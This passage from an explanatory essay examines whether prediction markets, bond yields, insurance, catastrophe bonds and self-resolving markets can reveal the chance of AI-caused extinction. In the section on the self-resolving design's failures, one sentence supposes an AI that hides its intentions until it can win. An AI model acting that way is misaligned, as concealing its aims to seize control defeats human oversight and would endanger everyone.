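Existing data could settle some of this. A researcher could take every real-money contract that traded below 5 cents with more than a year to run, and count how many paid out. Le excludes prices that low, and Bürgi and colleagues look only at a contract's last ten days. Contracts on hurricanes, epidemics, coups and bank failures would be more useful for this than contracts on sport. If those priced at 2 cents had paid out about 2% of the time, we would have some reason to trust a 2-cent price on an AI disaster. Polymarket's nuclear contracts of 2023 and 2025 can't settle it alone, because both would probably pay nothing whether the true chance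 was 1% or 10%.

An exchange could test the claim about private knowledge by listing a contract on a government order to halt a training run, with the same wording as a question on Manifold. If the real-money price climbed for a week before such an order while Manifold's stayed flat, that would be good evidence that the chance to make money had led traders to reveal information the public did not have, especially if bond yields and other market prices had not moved either. If the real-money and Manifold prices both jumped an hour after newspapers reported the order, the public could have learned the same thing from the reports.

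## What bonds, insurance and other markets show about AI risk

People who fear extinction can already act on that fear with real money by saving less. Someone who thinks the world may end soon has little reason to save for old age, and can sell bonds and spend the proceeds now. That person benefits straight away, whereas a Yes share on extinction would be worthless to its owner after the event. If enough people saved less, borrowers would have to offer higher interest rates to attract savings, and bond prices would fall.

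### Why fear and optimism both raise interest rates

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, should rise if investors expect AI either to push economic growth above 30% a year or to kill everyone. Rates would rise because people would save less in either case. People who expect to be far richer later would rather borrow and spend some of that wealth today, and people who expect AI to kill them have no use for savings.

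With the risk of extinction as a separate term, the standard formula is

r = ρ + h + γg

Here r is the real interest rate, and ρ is the return people want just for waiting. The yearly chance of extinction is h, and g is the yearly growth in what people consume. γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. If γ is 1, someone whose consumption doubles values an extra dollar half as much. Chow and colleagues include h in ρ and write 1/σ instead of γ. Economists usually choose values of σ that put γ between 0.5 and 5.

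The annual chance of extinction adds to the interest rate almost one for one, because a lender gets nothing useful back if everyone dies. If that chance is 3%, the lender needs about three extra percentage points of interest a year to break even. The reversed bet between individuals relies on the same arithmetic. The table uses ρ = 1% and γ = 1.

| What investors expect | h | g | r |
|---|---|---|---|
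| Ordinary growth | 0% | 1% | 2% |
| Ordinary growth and a risk of extinction | 3% | 1% | 5% |
| Faster growth from AI | 0% | 4% | 5% |
| Some of each | 1.5% | 2.5% | 5% |
| Explosive growth from AI | 0% | 30% | 31% |

If the real interest rate rose from 2% to 5%, the rise alone wouldn't show whether investors feared extinction or expected a boom. Rates on loans of different lengths might show when investors expected the change, because a danger in the 2040s would raise 20-year rates but not two-year rates. They wouldn't show whether that change was extinction or a boom. Share prices are even harder to interpret. A boom would raise companies' profits, but it would also raise the interest rate at which investors discount those profits, and fear of extinction would lower share prices.

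The growth half of the argument has exceptions. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If AI kept inventing new goods that people badly wanted, an extra dollar might stay valuable however rich they became, so they would have no reason to save less. The same is true if people care only about being richer than their neighbours. Chow and colleagues accept both points and note that extinction risk would raise rates even then. A jump in real rates would then be more alarming, because growth could not explain it.

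Uncertainty also lowers rates, since people save more when they don't know what is coming. In a common version of the formula, the reduction is half of γ² times the variance of growth. If γ is 2 and yearly growth has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the reduction is two points. Investors who thought AI might make them rich or poor could therefore offset much of the rise in rates caused by investors who thought it might kill them.

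Chow and colleagues tested whether expected growth moves real rates. They used inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with consumer prices, and professional forecasts of growth and inflation from 89 countries. Ten-year real rates were higher where forecasters expected faster growth over ten years. This is decent support for the formula at growth rates of a few per cent, but growth of 30% and a 3% yearly chance of extinction are both far outside the data.

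### What yields do when companies release AI models

Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, measured how US bond yields changed around leading companies' releases of new AI models. The July 2026 revision covers 30 release dates for models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, from the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 to December 2025. They tracked yields from 30 trading days before each release to 30 trading days after, starting early because outside testers sometimes see a model before its release.

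Yields fell by an average of more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and the drop lasted about six weeks. Inflation-linked yields fell too, so lower expected inflation wasn't the only cause. Andrews and Farboodi had also found a drop in an earlier version of the paper, which covered only 2023 and 2024.

Thirty dates is a small sample, and a lot else happened in those three years. To see what chance could produce, Andrews and Farboodi picked random dates within the same calendar years 5,000 times and measured yields around them. With a window of 15 trading days on each side, and a correction for testing many maturities at once, the results for the actual release dates were significant at the usual 5% threshold, but with 30 days on each side they were not. A second test, which kept the release dates and shifted the yields in time, gave weaker results.

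They also used Metaculus, a forecasting site without betting, to sort the releases. The median forecast date for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the other 13. Yields fell mostly around the first 17.

The formula predicts the opposite if each advance makes investors expect a boom or fear extinction. Taken literally, it implies that the average release lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction, or such abundance that money stops mattering) by 0.098 percentage points, or lowered expected growth by 0.049 points if γ is 2. Thirty reductions of 0.098 points would come to almost three percentage points, about the whole ten-year real yield in December 2026. It is hard to believe that investors became that much calmer about AI over three years, and Andrews and Farboodi call the model's assumptions restrictive.

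The drop could have happened without investors becoming calmer. The gains from AI may go mainly to shareholders who save much of what they earn, and who may put some of it into safe bonds. Or AI may improve the government's finances and make its debt safer, which is the explanation Howard Kung and James Paron favour in The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*. Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) also found that yields fell around releases of closed models and rose around releases of models that anyone could download.

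The economist Caleb Maresca has built models of AI that give opposite results for interest rates. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), households race to own more before AI arrives, and one-year interest rates rise to between 10% and 16%. In a later model, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls nearly to zero. If changing who gains from AI can reasonably produce either result, a bond yield isn't much of a guide to what investors think AI will do.

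Andrews and Farboodi's theory also helps explain why an extinction contract would provide so little information. They show that the ratio between the prices of two assets that pay on the same date doesn't depend on the chance that money will be worthless by then. This applies to a No share on extinction and a safe government bond due on the same day. If traders became more afraid of extinction, both prices would fall together, so the bond's price already reflects any information the No share's price would contain.

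### Real yields in late 2026

Long-term real yields are high by recent standards. Ten-year inflation-linked Treasury bonds (TIPS) yielded 2.95% above inflation in early December, according to Lange's *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation* (2026). In August the government sold 30-year TIPS at a real yield of 2.973%, the highest at such a sale in nearly 25 years, according to Tipswatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026).

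Some of the rise coincided with the online panic about extinction in September. FRED's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 10-Year Constant Maturity* (2026) shows the monthly yield rising from 2.18% in June to 2.40% in August, 2.64% in September and 2.78% in October. Because the yield was already climbing before September and there were more ordinary reasons for it to move, that month's rise of about a quarter of a percentage point doesn't show that investors were pricing in extinction.

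EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026) reports that the real Treasury yield rose from 2.63% to 2.92% in ten days in November. Morningstar's *Treasury Yields Fall, German Bunds' Tick Higher* (2026) attributes that week's rise in Treasury yields to inflation data and hints from the Federal Reserve of higher rates. The government can also move yields. When the Treasury said in August that it would double its purchases of its own long-term bonds, 30-year yields briefly fell by about 0.09 percentage points.

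The longer trend is also hard to attribute to AI. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, studied the natural rate, which is roughly the real short-term interest rate once temporary shocks have passed. Most estimates of it have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. They added up the changes in four estimates over the three days around each of 52 pieces of news about government budgets, and did the same for 26 AI releases. The budget news accounted for about a fifth of the rise. Around the AI releases, the estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points. News from the Federal Reserve didn't explain the rise either, and Christensen and Rudebusch call the rise a puzzle.

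But this method covers only three days around a product launch, so it would miss the change if people grew more afraid of AI, or more hopeful, over months of reading about it.

An even bigger difficulty is that widespread fear would move the rate only slightly. This table converts a chance of extinction over a longer period into the formula's yearly h, assuming the same risk each year.

| Chance of extinction | If spread over 10 years | If spread over 30 years |
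|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.0 points | 0.4 points |
| 20% | 2.2 points | 0.7 points |
| 50% | 6.7 points | 2.3 points |
| 90% | 20.6 points | 7.4 points |

If every investor put the chance of extinction at 10% over 30 years, the real rate would be about 0.4 points higher. The ten-year yield moved almost that much in those ten days in November. Economists can't isolate the effect of extinction risk because nobody knows the other terms precisely. With ρ and g both at 1%, a yield of 2.95% fits a yearly extinction risk of about 1% if γ is 1, and none if γ is 2.

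Bond yields are more useful for ruling things out. Investors as a whole clearly don't put a 90% probability on AI killing everyone within ten years, or real yields would be above 20%. In the forum post where they first made their argument, Chow and colleagues similarly concluded from low 30- to 50-year real rates that either transformative AI was a long way off or the market was badly wrong.

### Whether worried investors can move the market

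The market could plausibly be wrong. Few of the people who manage pension funds or central-bank reserves are likely to have a view on AI and extinction, and many must hold government bonds whatever they think. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (March 2026), Halperin discussed why interest rates did not yet reflect Silicon Valley's expectations of growth. If interest rates don't reflect expectations of a boom, which many rich people hold, they are unlikely to reflect the fears of a smaller group.

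Suppose investors with 2% of the money put the yearly chance of extinction at 10% and everyone else puts it at zero. If the interest rate reflected the wealth-weighted average of these estimates, it would rise by 0.2 percentage points. An AI researcher who is terrified of extinction but has only $50,000 in bonds can sell only that much before having to borrow, and a bank will base the loan on their income and house, however strong their convictions are.

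A few well-funded believers could in theory correct the market price by borrowing long-term bonds, selling them, and buying them back for less once real yields had risen. If the yield on a 30-year inflation-linked bond with a single payment at the end rose from 3% to 6%, its price would fall by 58%, giving those who had bet on the fall a large profit. This is a good trade for someone who expects an AI boom, because they expect to be alive to spend the profit.

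Shorting bonds is a worse trade for someone who expects extinction. As with reselling a Yes share, they make money only if other investors become frightened in time, and until then they must keep paying interest on the bonds they borrowed. A hedge fund whose clients can withdraw their money each quarter could be right about AI and still close before other investors agreed. So if bond prices show no sign of extinction fears, that is fair evidence that the investors who control most of the money don't expect extinction, but much weaker evidence that well-informed people don't.

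People who do expect it may not change their saving much either. Someone who thinks they have a 20% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe still has to plan for the 80% chance that they will need a pension. The sensible response is to save a little less, and many people probably wouldn't bother to make such a small change.

### Insurers' exclusions and limits

Insurers also stand to lose money if AI goes wrong, because they may have to pay for lawsuits against companies that use it. Some would rather not cover this risk, and in January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude claims arising from generative AI.

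Insurers may have written these clauses because their business depends on losses not happening all at once. House fires in different towns are mostly independent, but a fault in one popular AI model could hit thousands of customers in the same week. An insurer might refuse that risk even if it thought the fault was very unlikely, or because it had no past claims to base a price on. The clauses therefore don't necessarily show that insurers judge AI to be dangerous, just as the usual exclusion of war from home insurance doesn't show how likely they think a war is.

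Where insurers do cover AI, policy limits keep premiums from reflecting the size of the largest losses, which are the ones most relevant to extinction risk. Suppose a company has a 1% chance each year of a $5 million AI accident and a 0.1% chance of a $10 billion one. Under a policy that pays at most $10 million, the insurer expects to pay $50,000 a year for the smaller accident and $10,000 for the larger. If the larger accident would cost $10 trillion instead, the insurer would still expect to pay $10,000 a year for it, so the premium would be the same.

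An insurer convinced that AI had a 20% chance of causing extinction would have no reason to raise its premiums, because nobody would be left to file a claim. Premiums could help us estimate the risk of everyday harm from AI, such as bad medical advice or faulty software, if insurers published them in enough detail. But premiums also include expenses, profit and a margin for uncertainty about the odds, and for AI that margin may be the largest part.

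### Catastrophe bonds and shared pools

A catastrophe bond would come closer to an AI disaster contract. Investors put, say, $100 million into a safe account and earn interest on it, plus an extra payment from the insurer that arranged the bond. If a specified disaster happens before the bond ends, the insurer keeps the $100 million. Otherwise, the investors get it back. Their position is much like that of people who hold fully collateralized No shares. Most of these bonds cover storms and earthquakes, but in January 2023 Beazley, a London insurer, arranged a $45 million bond covering cyberattacks. Investors in a bond like that could lose money because of an AI-run attack, but its price wouldn't separate that risk from the risk of ordinary hacking.

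Suppose a bond on AI accidents paid investors seven percentage points a year above the safe rate. If investors demanded a premium of twice their expected losses, the price would imply a 3.5% yearly chance of losing everything. If they demanded four times their expected losses, because nobody has a tested model of AI accidents, the same price would imply a yearly chance of less than 2%. Investors in hurricane bonds can at least compare the price with a century of weather records.

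Extinction would drop out of this price as well, just as it would from the price of an AI disaster contract.

AI companies could also share their losses in a pool, as American nuclear operators do. Under a law from 1957, each operator buys private insurance, and all of them must contribute if an accident costs more than that insurance covers. A similar pool might be useful for AI because it gives companies a reason to watch each other's safety. But the main payments come after an accident, so the public would have no price to read beforehand. The nuclear operators' liability is also capped, and an AI pool would surely need a similar cap, which would again exclude the largest disasters.

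### Paying traders before the outcome

All of these prices depend on what people expect to receive or lose while money still has value. Some economists and computer scientists have proposed markets that pay traders without waiting for the outcome. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes one that pays each trader according to how well they predicted the forecast of a later, better-informed trader.

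Traders arrive one at a time. Each sees every earlier forecast, adds whatever they know themselves, and gives a probability. After each forecast the market closes with a small fixed probability, such as 1%, so nobody knows who will be last. The last few traders get a flat fee. Everyone before them gets a payment that depends on whether they moved the forecast towards the final one or away from it. If p is the forecast a trader found, q is the forecast they gave and f is the final one, the payment is proportional to

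f × ln(q/p) + (1 − f) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

Suppose the forecast for extinction by 2040 is 10%, a trader raises it to 20%, and the payout scale is $100. If the final forecast is 25%, the trader earns $8.49. If it returns to 10%, the trader loses $3.67. A trader who doesn't change the forecast gets nothing. Payouts depend on the final forecast, so traders can receive and spend the money next week even when the question is about extinction.

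The design relies on the last trader knowing more than the earlier ones, because they will have seen all the earlier forecasts and will have some information of their own. An earlier trader who expects this should find that their best guess at the final forecast is their own honest forecast today. They might still be tempted to exaggerate, because a confident final forecast that agrees with theirs pays better than a hesitant one. The last few traders are therefore paid a flat fee, so that everyone with money at stake is followed by several people whose independent information should offset any attempt to mislead.

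Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that no trader expects to gain by lying if all the others tell the truth. Other equilibria exist, including one in which everybody repeats the same number regardless of what they know, but that one pays nothing, so traders have a reason to avoid it. The design can also run as an ordinary-looking market in which a Yes share pays the final forecast, so each share pays 25 cents if the last trader says 25%.

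### Where the design could fail for extinction

The proof assumes that traders start from the same beliefs and differ only in what they have since learned, which is plainly false for extinction. Two researchers can read the same papers and work in the same building, yet put the risk at 1% and 50%. A trader would then have to guess whether the last person to trade was likely to have a high or low estimate, so the price would partly reflect who uses the site.

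It also assumes that each trader's information is independent of the others', given the truth, but most people who forecast AI risk read the same company reports and handful of blogs. Ten traders who have all read the same alarming post add little more information than one. Later traders may then fail to correct an error, and the final forecast may simply repeat the popular view, even though traders were paid for it.

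The last trader in a market on extinction might not know much more than the first. On some questions, evidence builds up steadily, so a forecaster in 2030 will know more than one in 2026. Whether that holds for extinction depends on how it would happen. If dangerous AI systems gave years of warning, later traders would see the signs, and earlier traders would have good reason to anticipate them. But if an AI hid its intentions until it could win, the last trader before extinction would know no more than anyone else, and a trader who made a reassuring forecast would profit.

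Manipulation is easier than in an ordinary market because the bets are never settled against a real outcome. If a fifth of the traders were campaigners who wanted a high number or AI company employees who wanted a low one, there would be about a one-in-five chance that one of them made the final forecast. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest averaging several final forecasts or having trusted people make them. The second idea should work better, but traders would then be predicting what a panel will say, and it might be simpler to ask the panel.

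Small probabilities are a problem here too, because correcting them earns too little for most people to do much research. A trader who correctly cuts the forecast from 1% to 0.1%, a tenfold correction, earns 67 cents on the same $100 scale.

There is little experimental evidence. Ahlstrom-Vij, in *Self-resolving Information Markets*, ran a laboratory experiment on a simpler version, which pays according to the market's own price, and found that people could trade in it much as they do in an ordinary market, perhaps because they took the question at face value and didn't try to outguess each other. It is less clear that they would behave this way with large sums at stake. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) calls such a market "a bubble without a fundamental value". It discusses researchers who settled markets on scientific replications at their final prices because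 the replications were taking too long, and points out that this proves nothing, since the traders had expected to be paid on the actual results. Srinivasan and colleagues themselves say real-world tests are the most important work still to do.

No real-money exchange appears to have tried their design on any question. The nearest plan is in *Save 2050* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026), which proposes a worldwide forecasting system that would score distant predictions partly by comparing forecasters with each other. Kalshi came close by accident when it settled its contract on Khamenei at the last price before his death, so a Yes share paid what other traders had thought it was worth.

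The design also fits an exchange's business badly. On Kalshi and Polymarket, traders pay each other and the exchange collects fees, but this design needs somebody to fund the rewards and the flat fees. A registered exchange would also have to certify that the contract was not easy to manipulate, which would be awkward when one person's forecast decides what everyone else is paid.
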